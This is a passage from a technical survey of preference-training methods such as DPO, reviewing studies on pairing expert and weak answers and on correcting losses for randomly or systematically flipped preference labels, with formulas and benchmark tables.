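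An answer that does appear in the data gains probability if it wins more often than the model predicts, and loses probability if it wins less often. For example, an expert answer that wins 83% of its comparisons would become less likely if the model had predicted 90%.

In a real network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so a change that makes one answer more likely usually makes similar answers more likely too, including answers missing from the data. In the experiment with bold headings, for example, the trained model went far beyond every answer in its data. This effect is probably strong for matters of degree, such as more detail or more careful checking, and weak for a fact or method that no answer contains. If every summary in a pool leaves out the deadline, no comparison favours including it.

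### How DPO multiplies a rare answer

Pan and colleagues also worked out where DPO ends up if training runs to completion. Write π_w(y) for the share of chosen answers that are y, and π_l(y) for the share of rejected answers that are y. They assume that the two answers in a pair are independent, so that knowing the chosen one tells you nothing about the rejected one. Then the odds that A beats B in the data are

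[π_w(A)/π_l(A)] ÷ [π_w(B)/π_l(B)]

The odds implied by the model are

[π(A)/π_ref(A)]^β ÷ [π(B)/π_ref(B)]^β

The DPO loss is lowest when the two sets of odds match for every pair of answers, which gives

π(y) ∝ [π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β) × π_ref(y)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The formula holds even if the judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: expert, middling and poor. Expert answers make up 10% of the chosen answers and 2% of the rejected ones, which makes them 6% of the pool.

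| | Expert | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Chosen answers | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Rejected answers | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Chosen share ÷ rejected share | 5 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| After SFT on the chosen answers | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| After DPO, β = 1 | 20.7% | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| After DPO, β = 0.5 | 50.1% | 44.9% | 5.0% |

With β = 1, the expert answer gets 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 before rescaling, the middling one 0.71 and the poor one 0.25. The total is 1.21, so the expert answer's share is about 21%. Halving β squares the ratios, so the expert answer gets 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 out of a total of 2.50, or 50%. Imitating the chosen answers would give it only 10%.

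The formula depends on how often expert answers win relative to how often they lose, not on how common they are. If they made up only 0.6% of the pool, with 1% of the chosen answers and 0.2% of the rejected ones, the ratio would still be 5 and DPO with β = 1 would still raise them to about 20%. But the ratio is harder to estimate when expert answers are rare. In 1,000 such pairs, an expert answer wins ten times and loses twice, so two wrong labels could lower the ratio from 5 to 2.

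The gain vanishes if judges can't tell that expert answers are better and reject them as often as they choose them. Suppose expert answers make up 6% of both the chosen and rejected groups, while middling answers make up 62% of the chosen and 36% of the rejected. The chosen-to-rejected ratio for expert answers is then 1, and their share of the model's output falls from 5% to 4.5% with β = 1 and to 3.3% with β = 0.5, because the share of middling answers grows.

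Real training stops before it reaches these percentages. With β = 0.1, the value Pan and colleagues used in their experiments, the formula would put more than 99.9% of the probability on the expert answer, but they made only two passes through their data.

Pan and colleagues take the formula to mean that a model can't become much better than the chosen answers. They point out that when β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the trained model reproduces the chosen answers exactly. Their reading is too strong as a general claim. In the example with β = 0.5, expert answers are five times as common after training as among the chosen answers, so the model's answers are much better than the *average* chosen answer. But the formula only moves probability between answers in the data, so it can't explain a model that surpasses the best of them.

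### Better answers or wider gaps?

To test which part of a pair matters more, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model sorted the answers into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Geng and colleagues also used, on different combinations of these answers. They tested the trained models on maths (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). They also used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with another model's and the score is corrected for length.

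| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
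| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9 points, although the reward model's score changed more for the rejected answers (5.3 points) than for the chosen ones (4.0). Pan and colleagues' table suggests that the rejected answer's quality has a small effect. On three of the five benchmarks, the score rose at every step as the rejected answer got worse, and on all five, pairing the best answer with the worst beat pairing it with a high-quality one. Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the rejected answer's quality has no consistent effect.

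A smaller dataset, built on 4,603 prompts from the volunteer project Open Assistant, showed no such trend for rejected answers. Training on its low/worst pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 15.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5, which shows that weak pairs can make a model worse on some benchmarks.

Improving the chosen answer while keeping the rejected one the same also widens the quality gap between them, so the table can't fully separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built more datasets from UltraFeedback in which either the chosen answer's quality or the gap changed while the other stayed roughly constant.

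| What changed | Reward score of chosen answers | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers, wide gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 (+8.7) |
| Better answers, narrow gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 (+7.1) |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 (+1.4) |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 (+0.8) |

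Each one-point increase in answer quality on the reward model's scale added between 2.3 and 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, while each one-point increase in the gap added between 0.3 and 0.9. A reward model sorted the answers and an AI judge marked the results, so any bias they share would exaggerate the effect of quality. On GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller. Better answers added 0.7 and 2.8 points, and a wider gap added nothing.

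### Two studies of the same model

These results seem to contradict those of Geng and colleagues, who trained the same model on a 3B model's answers and did as well as with data from much stronger writers. The table compares the gains from the best dataset in each study.

| Benchmark | Geng and colleagues, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | Pan and colleagues, best over worst |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +23.9 | +23.8 |
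| GSM8K | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| IFEval | +7.3 | +3.1 |
| MMLU | +3.3 | +2.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +10.9 | +15.4 |

On these figures, the low-quality answers did at least as well on four of the five. The comparison favours them, though, because Geng and colleagues generated about 265,000 pairs and tuned their training settings, while Pan and colleagues used about a sixth as many pairs and one setting, and averaged three runs.

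The AlpacaEval 2 scores of the models that wrote the preferred answers explain some of the disagreement. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 12.2, Qwen 3B 17.8 and Llama 3B 18.7, so on this benchmark the two 3B models' answers were better than the 8B model's own. Only Qwen 1.5B, at 7.2, was worse. Training the 8B model to prefer the 3B models' answers raised its score by 23.9 and 12.7 points, while training it to prefer the 1.5B model's answers raised it by 3.6. Pan and colleagues found that chosen answers matter most on this benchmark, and Geng and colleagues' data shows much the same thing. Something else matters too, since the two 3B models scored about the same but one produced nearly twice the gain of the other.

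The choice of benchmarks also explains part of the difference in results. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers stopped helping once those answers were as good as the model's own, but they measured this by averaging eleven benchmarks. A ten-point rise on AlpacaEval 2 alone raises that average by less than one point.

The findings still conflict in two places. In Pan and colleagues' data, going from low to best chosen answers also added 3.4 points on MMLU and 6.1 on TruthfulQA, more than Geng and colleagues' flat curve would lead one to expect. Pan and colleagues' theory also cannot account for the model's gains on GSM8K from weaker models' answers. These conflicts may be partly due to how each team made its pairs. Geng and colleagues used one writer for all the chosen answers, so these were better on average but often not on a given prompt, whereas Pan and colleagues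 sorted the answers to each prompt separately. The teams also measured the gap on different scales, so even Pan and colleagues' narrowest gap may have been wide enough that widening it further could add little.

### Choosing pairs from many candidates

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner test. It examines which two answers to pair when a model can write hundreds of answers to a prompt and a reward model can score them all. The usual choice is to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that this works with five answers per prompt, but results don't improve, and sometimes get worse, as the number rises to 200.

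They then took seven answers from each set of 200: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest to five points defined by the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ. They trained each of four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair. The table gives some of the AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: μ | Chosen: μ+σ | Chosen: μ+2σ | Chosen: highest |
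|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ+σ | – | – | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| μ | – | 36.0 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| μ−σ | 31.3 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| μ−2σ | 38.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Lowest | 37.7 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 |

Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers helps up to a point, beyond which the quality of the chosen answer makes the difference. With the chosen answer fixed at μ+2σ, widening the gap from one standard deviation to two added 13 points, and widening it further added almost nothing. With the gap fixed at two standard deviations, moving both answers up the scale raised the score from 38.8 to 43.7 and then to 47.8. The base versions of Llama and Mistral followed roughly the same pattern, but Mistral-7B-Instruct kept improving as the gap widened to four standard deviations.

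Using the lowest answer as the rejected one lowered the score by about five points compared with using one at μ−2σ. Training on pairs of the highest and lowest answers gave the lowest loss but a worse model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers is probably an odd failure that a model can learn to avoid without learning much about quality. Xiao and colleagues instead choose the highest of all the answers and reject the lowest of only five, and with this rule more samples did help. For a pool with a few expert answers, the corresponding choice would be to pair the expert's answer with an ordinary bad one rather than the worst available.

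Including the model's own answers can help too. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues replaced the rejected answer with the best of eight answers from the starting model, then used the reward model to pick which of the two was preferred. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers in the rest of the data were excellent, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were mediocre.

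When people provide the labels, a wide gap also makes each label more likely to be right. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations and used it to estimate the gap in each pair. GPT-4 then judged 512 of the pairs twelve times each. Its judgments matched the original labels 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. Dropping pairs with small gaps produced better reward models, and better language models after RLHF, even though it left less data. Pan and colleagues could not have seen this benefit, because a reward model had ordered all their pairs, so small gaps brought no extra disagreement between people.

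*DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) changes what the model learns from each pair instead of discarding pairs. Its loss has three parts, which train the model to imitate the chosen answer, to prefer it to the rejected one, and to make the rejected one less likely. GPT-4's ratings of the answers set the weight of each part. If both answers are good, the model only imitates the chosen one, so it never learns to avoid a good answer. If one is good and the other poor, all three parts apply. If both are poor, the model only learns to avoid the rejected one. This last rule discards comparisons between poor answers, which are the source of delta learning's gains. Filtered DPO also loses such comparisons, because it drops a pair when the chosen answer is worse than what the model can write itself. DPL's rule may be the wrong one where weak answers still differ in useful ways.

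### Telling the model where an answer came from

Some pools contain no comparisons between answers, and the developer knows only which answers came from the better source. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presented an early method for this case and tested it on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. GPT-4 had written the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 had written the answers in the rest.

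The method is a modified form of supervised fine-tuning. Each conversation begins with a marker for its source, so the model learns two ways of answering instead of a blend. Answers from GPT-4 get full weight in the loss, and answers from GPT-3.5 get a tenth of that. Because there are over ten times as many GPT-3.5 answers, the two sources have about equal total weight. When people use the finished model, the prompt always includes the GPT-4 marker.

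| Training of Llama 2 13B | Average win rate on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-3.5 answers only | 42.8% |
| SFT on everything | 52.7% |
| SFT on GPT-4 answers only | 64.5% |
| Different weights, no markers | 60.5% |
| Markers, equal weights | 74.0% |
| Markers and different weights | 77.3% |

Adding 64,000 weaker conversations to the 6,000 expert ones lowered the win rate by 12 points under ordinary SFT, but raised it by 13 points with markers and weights. Most of the benefit came from the markers. The model could apparently learn from GPT-3.5 how conversations generally go without also adopting the quality of its answers. Wang and colleagues also found that removing up to 40% of the GPT-4 conversations hurt more than removing the same percentage of the GPT-3.5 ones, even though it removed less than a tenth as many conversations.

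GPT-4 judged the answers on all three benchmarks, which may favour a model that imitates GPT-4. The method also treats every answer from the better source as equally good, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is too simple. But it can use the source of each training answer instead of a judge's rating, and a developer with a few expert answers nearly always knows which ones they are.

### Setting demonstrations against the model's own answers

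If there are only a handful of expert answers, the model itself can supply the poor ones. DITTO, a method from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), needs fewer than ten demonstrations. It first runs a short round of SFT on them. The model then makes several attempts at each of the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the demonstration to its own attempts. This cycle then repeats with new attempts. Of the comparisons, 70% compare a demonstration with a current attempt, 20% compare one with an attempt from an earlier round, and 10% compare a later attempt with an earlier one.

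The labels require no extra annotation, but they assume that the expert's answer is better than the model's and that each round improves on the one before. The first assumption is safe when the aim is to write like a particular person, but doubtful when the model may already be the better writer. Shaikh and colleagues usually observed the second but can't guarantee it.

Shaikh and colleagues used DITTO to train Mistral 7B to write like each of 20 authors, with seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to the author's real writing. DITTO won 77% of comparisons, against 65% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 59% for GPT-4 with the same seven texts in its prompt. In a study with 16 people who judged emails written for them, DITTO won 69% and SFT 56%. Most of the benefit came from the first three demonstrations. They also estimate that asking a person for comparisons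 instead would take about ten times as many examples.

DITTO's lead over SFT is surprising because Pan and colleagues also proved that if every rejected answer comes from the current model and β is small, DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for straying from the reference model. A small β gives every pair nearly equal weight. The pushes away from the model's own answers then cancel out on average, leaving only the pull towards the chosen answers, because the model produces each answer in proportion to its probability and the probabilities add up to one. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, the two methods scored within a point of each other on four benchmarks, and DPO led by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.

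The theorem doesn't fully apply to DITTO, since 30% of its comparisons involve attempts from earlier rounds. Those comparisons seem to matter. In tests on one group of authors, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 63.6% without the comparisons between demonstrations and earlier attempts, and to 57.3% when the model wrote all its attempts at the start. It fell to 45.8% when the reference model was updated along with the trained one, which lets the trained model drift further from where it began. A model trained by SFT on only seven texts can easily memorise them, and much of DITTO's advantage may come from preventing this. Plain imitation may do nearly as well when there are tens of thousands of good answers, because memorisation is then less of a problem.

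More recent methods use the same contrast for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an explicit reward, a measure of quality that would explain the expert's behaviour. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes a way to train a reward model and a language model together on demonstrations alone, with better results than SFT. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal train a small classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers, using only a few features of each answer. They use the classifier's score as a reward, either to pick the best of several answers or to train the model further. This improved models with and without earlier SFT.

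An explicit reward can score new answers to new prompts, so a few demonstrations are useful beyond the prompts they were written for. As with single pairs of writers, the risk is that the reward will score the expert's formatting habits as quality. If the reward uses only a few readable features, a developer can at least check which ones it depends on.

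## How many wrong labels can preference training tolerate?

An expert answer helps only if the labels mark it as the better one. If labels flip at random, with the same probability ε for every pair, preference training can in principle tolerate any ε below one half, but the amount of data it needs grows steeply as ε approaches one half.

### The cost of random flips

Count each correct label as +1 and each flipped one as −1. The average label is then

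(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε

At a flip rate of ε, the average is 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 when 10% of labels are flipped and 0.2 when 40% are. The chance variation between labels does not shrink with this average. Averaging over n labels reduces that variation by a factor of √n, so reaching the same error as with no flips takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

| Flip rate | Average signal | Data needed | What 10,000 labels are worth |
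|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1× | 10,000 correct labels |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6× | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8× | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25× | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25× | 400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100× | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | no amount is enough | 0 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a bound of this form for a version of DPO that corrects for flips: the error in what the model learns is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of pairs. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate ε and that the reference model's answers vary in all the ways that matter. Because the bound is an upper limit on the error, a particular task may need less data than the table suggests.

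When 50% of the labels are wrong, they are no better than coin tosses. Above 50%, they favor the worse response more often than the better one. A judge who is wrong 70% of the time produces the same labels as one with the opposite taste who is wrong 30% of the time, so the developer can't tell the two apart from the labels alone. DPO would learn the reverse of what the developer wants, and more data would strengthen the mistake. But if the developer discovers the problem another way, such as by having an expert check a few pairs, they can swap every label and have an ordinary dataset with 30% of its labels wrong.

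### Why some tasks tolerate more

The table gives the relative effect of flipped labels, but an easy task may need only a few hundred correct labels to begin with. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied what makes a task easy in this sense. They use the network's internal activity to represent each prompt as a point on a sphere. Prompts that call for one answer are clustered around one direction, and prompts that call for the opposite answer are clustered around another.

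If the clusters are tight and far apart, and training stops after a limited number of steps, the model provably makes almost no errors on new pairs until the flip rate ε is very close to one half. The gap between this tolerable flip rate and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of training pairs. If the clusters are loose or close together, the model needs more data even when no labels are flipped, and the amount needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

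Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two of Anthropic's datasets for evaluating model behaviour, raising the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five points. One dataset concerned the desire to remove safety precautions, and its two clusters had centres 5.1 units apart. The other concerned willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties who cannot communicate), and its centres were 18.3 units apart. Accuracy held steady up to a higher flip rate on the acausal-trade dataset, while on the safety dataset it soon began to fall almost linearly. The same happened with IPO and SLiC, which use loss functions shaped differently from DPO's.

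Separation also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated both datasets best and tolerated the most flips, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them worst and tolerated the fewest. A developer could therefore measure separation before training to judge whether the labels need correcting. However, Im and Li measured only how often the model ordered pairs correctly, and flips may do more harm to the answers a model writes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that a 10% rise in flips can reduce a model's win rate by 30%.

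### Correcting the loss

With unlimited data, randomly flipping fewer than half the labels would not change which answer DPO favours, but DPO would learn a weaker preference. Suppose accurate judges prefer A to B 90% of the time. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, DPO learns a 66% preference for A instead.

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, reduces the influence of each label. Write L(A over B) for the ordinary DPO loss with A as the chosen answer, and L(B over A) for the loss with the label swapped. When the label favours A, the new loss is

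(1 − ε) L(A over B) + ε L(B over A)

This is a form of label smoothing, which treats each label as probably correct rather than certain. With ε = 10%, training widens the margin on a pair until the implied chance that A is better reaches 90%, and narrows it if the chance goes higher. This limits how much any single wrong label can change the model. But flipped labels already weaken the average signal, and smoothing weakens it again, to (1 − 2ε)² of its original strength.

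Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) L(A over B) − ε L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 30%, this comes to 1.75 L(A over B) − 0.75 L(B over A). Suppose A is better, so that 70% of labels favour A and 30% favour B. Averaged over all the labels, L(A over B) has a weight of 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and L(B over A) has a weight of 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0. The average loss is therefore L(A over B), the same as DPO would have with correct labels.

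The table shows the preference that each method would learn, given unlimited data, when the true preference is 90%.

| Flip rate | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 76% | 90% |
| 30% | 66% | 56% | 90% |
| 40% | 58% | 52% | 90% |

Robust DPO corrects for flipped labels only on average. Plain DPO weights its update on each pair by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the model fits the label. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every weight, where ε is the flip rate. The added weight is 0.75 at a flip rate of 30% and 2 at 40%. A wrong label therefore pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under plain DPO. The added weight never shrinks during training, so long training on a small dataset could widen the margins without limit, including those on flipped pairs.

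In Chowdhury and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned from 10,000 preference pairs to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. DPO scored 0.99 with correct labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. By the calculation above, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped are worth about 400 correct ones, so the task was easy. The researchers had also removed pairs with only a small gap between the two continuations. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, Llama-2-7B improved on its SFT version by 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with conservative DPO.

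The same corrections can be used with reward models. In the film-review task, a language model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.78 when its reward model had no correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. Smoothing helped here but had hurt DPO, so its effect depends on more than the average signal.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Both corrections need a value for ε. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. The held-out labels can contain flips too, because random flips pull every model's measured accuracy towards 50% without changing how the models rank. At a flip rate of 30%, true accuracies of 80% and 90% would appear as 62% and 66%, so telling them apart takes a larger test set.

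For robust DPO, overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the true rate is 30% and the developer assumes 20%, a 90% preference becomes 77%, which is too weak but still favors the right response. If the developer instead assumes 40%, the correction doubles every preference's distance from 50%. A 60% preference becomes 70%, and any preference above 75% overshoots 100%, so the loss rewards widening the margin without limit. Overestimating is less harmful in conservative DPO because it only weakens the preferences the model learns, though at an assumed rate of 50% the model learns nothing.

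### Training against the worst case

Distributionally robust methods train the model to do well on the worst case within a range of possible data around what the developer observed, so the developer doesn't have to choose one flip rate. Dr. DPO, an earlier method of this kind, considers shifts in all the data, including the prompts and answers. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too broad and that training should guard only against errors in the labels.

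Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a soft label q for each pair, which is the estimated probability that A is better. It could come from several annotators' votes or from an AI judge's stated confidence. The worst case moves q by

√(ρ q(1 − q))

against whichever answer the model currently favours, where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 60%, the shift is about 15 points. The label becomes 45% if the model favours A and 75% if it favours B, so training holds the model near indifference. The same happens to any pair with q between 35% and 65%. At q = 90% the shift is under 10 points, and the model still learns to prefer A. If each pair has only a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the shift is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

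Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using a reward model to supply the "true" soft labels. They added noise by mixing each label with its reverse, which made up 0%, 30% or 60% of the mix. The table shows how often the trained model's answers scored higher than the dataset's chosen answers.

| Method | No noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
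| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on this measure, but plain DPO and Dr. DPO both scored higher than DPO-PRO at 30% noise. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, Dr. DPO ranked first at 0% and 30% noise, and DPO-PRO ranked first only at 60%.

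DPO-PRO's lead at 60% is weak evidence that it learns well from noisy labels. At that level the labels are more wrong than right, so a method can rank first by learning less from them than the others do. Mixing also leaves every soft label between 40% and 60%, which DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 treats as too close to 50% to show which response is better.

In a second task, a model wrote rules for deciding which mothers a health programme should phone. At 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and plain DPO won 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and plain DPO won 55.0%. There is no obvious reason for noise to nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so chance may explain much of this result.

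Pessimistic training may be more useful against labeling errors that lean the same way, such as a preference for longer answers. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training a language model to match the scores of reward models and adding a penalty that makes it pessimistic. This method did about as well as DPO when trained on unbiased preference data and much better when trained on biased data.

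### Giving suspect pairs less weight

Another approach is to find the pairs that are probably mislabelled and reduce their weight or remove them. Without trusted labels, the main evidence is the model's own ranking of each pair, and at the start of training it ranks neither response higher. Zhu and colleagues worked out when reweighting is guaranteed to help. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, the flip rate must exceed the average probability that the model gives to the wrong order. That probability is 50% at the start, so the condition fails for every flip rate below one half, and reducing a pair's weight then loses more correct signal than noise. The condition can hold later, once the model ranks most correctly labelled pairs in the right order by a clear margin. By then, flipped labels account for more of the remaining loss, and DPO tends to memorise them.

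*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small second network to set the weights. This network takes the implicit rewards of the two answers and gives the pair a weight between 0 and 1. The language model then takes a trial training step with these weights. To check the result, the researchers translate some prompts into Chinese and back into English, which rewords them without changing their meaning. The network learns to set weights that make the language model prefer the same answer under both wordings. The check uses only pairs on which the language model is at least 60% confident.

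Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF with added random label flips. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Method | Summaries: 20% | 30% | 40% | HH-RLHF: 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| Robust DPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
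| Dr. DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| Learned weights | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

The learned weights separated flipped pairs from correct ones when flips were fairly rare. On the summaries with 20% of pairs flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, almost no separation, yet the model still beat plain DPO by 24 points. Some of the gain must therefore have another source, perhaps the smaller training steps that result when every pair has about half its normal weight. Using the language model's own confidence in each label as the weight, with no second network, worked about as well in two of the six settings.

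The HH-RLHF flip rates also understate the share of wrong labels, because the original labels already contain errors. If 20% were wrong to begin with, randomly flipping 40% would leave 44% wrong, which would raise the data needed from 25 times to about 69 times the amount needed with error-free labels.

Zhu and colleagues' PORT weights each token (a word or piece of a word) separately instead of giving the whole pair one weight. Even a wrong answer contains harmless words, so a flipped label need not affect every token equally. PORT compares the chosen and rejected answers position by position. Where the model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected answer's token than to the chosen one's, PORT treats the difference as a sign of a bad label and reduces the weight at that position.

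With 30% of AlpacaFarm's labels flipped, LLaMA2-7B had a win rate of 67.6% when trained with PORT and 56.8% with plain DPO. Qwen3-4B's win rate was 53.6% with PORT and 46.3% with plain DPO. SamS, a filtering method, did as well as PORT on Qwen3-4B, with 53.8%. On HH-RLHF, PORT's lead over plain DPO grew as the share of flipped labels increased.

| Flip rate | Win rate: plain DPO | Win rate: PORT | Safe answers: plain DPO | Safe answers: PORT |
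|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.3% | 68.5% | 45% | 56% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 67.6% | 42% | 55% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 65.9% | 38% | 53% |

These gains may not all come from finding bad tokens. With Zhu and colleagues' settings, PORT's weights can range only from about 1.1 to 2.0, so it never comes close to ignoring a token, and it gives every token more weight than plain DPO does. A fair test would give plain DPO the same overall increase in weight. Conservative DPO also beat plain DPO here, by 3.7 points on LLaMA2-7B, but it lost every comparison in Qu and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of these methods evidently depends on the training setup.

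### Do real errors look like random flips?

People make more labeling mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so an average error rate can understate how much data the hard pairs need. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 35% wrong. The easy pairs need 1.2 times as much data as they would with correct labels, and the hard pairs need 11 times as much. Using the 20% average for all pairs gives a figure of only 2.8 times. A model trained on such data could learn fine distinctions less well than obvious ones. When Zhu and colleagues made flipped labels more likely on close pairs, PORT's lead over plain DPO at the 40% noise level fell from 12.5 points to 9.

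The average is even less informative when errors concentrate on one kind of pair. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates vary between pairs, which is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to content. But an average of 20% could also mean that every label on long answers is wrong and every other label is right, which puts the flip rate for long answers well above one half.

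Xu and colleagues tested flips of roughly this kind. They scored each pair with a formula based on the answers' length, how improbable the text was under the model, and the model's reward margin. They then flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold, so similar pairs tended to flip together. The table shows how often Pythia-1B ordered test pairs correctly after training on HH Golden, a dataset with large gaps between chosen and rejected answers.

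| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 99.2% | 93.2% | 82.5% | 73.3% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 96.8% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

Plain DPO's accuracy stayed close to the share of correct labels, which was 90%, 80%, 70% or 60%. One would expect this if the model had learned the flips as a rule, ordering most pairs correctly but reversing the kinds of pairs that Xu and colleagues had flipped. Corrections that assume one flip rate for all pairs hardly helped when 30% or 40% of the labels were flipped.

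FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues' own method, estimates a separate flip rate ε for each pair from features such as length. If p is the model's implied chance that the chosen answer is better, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

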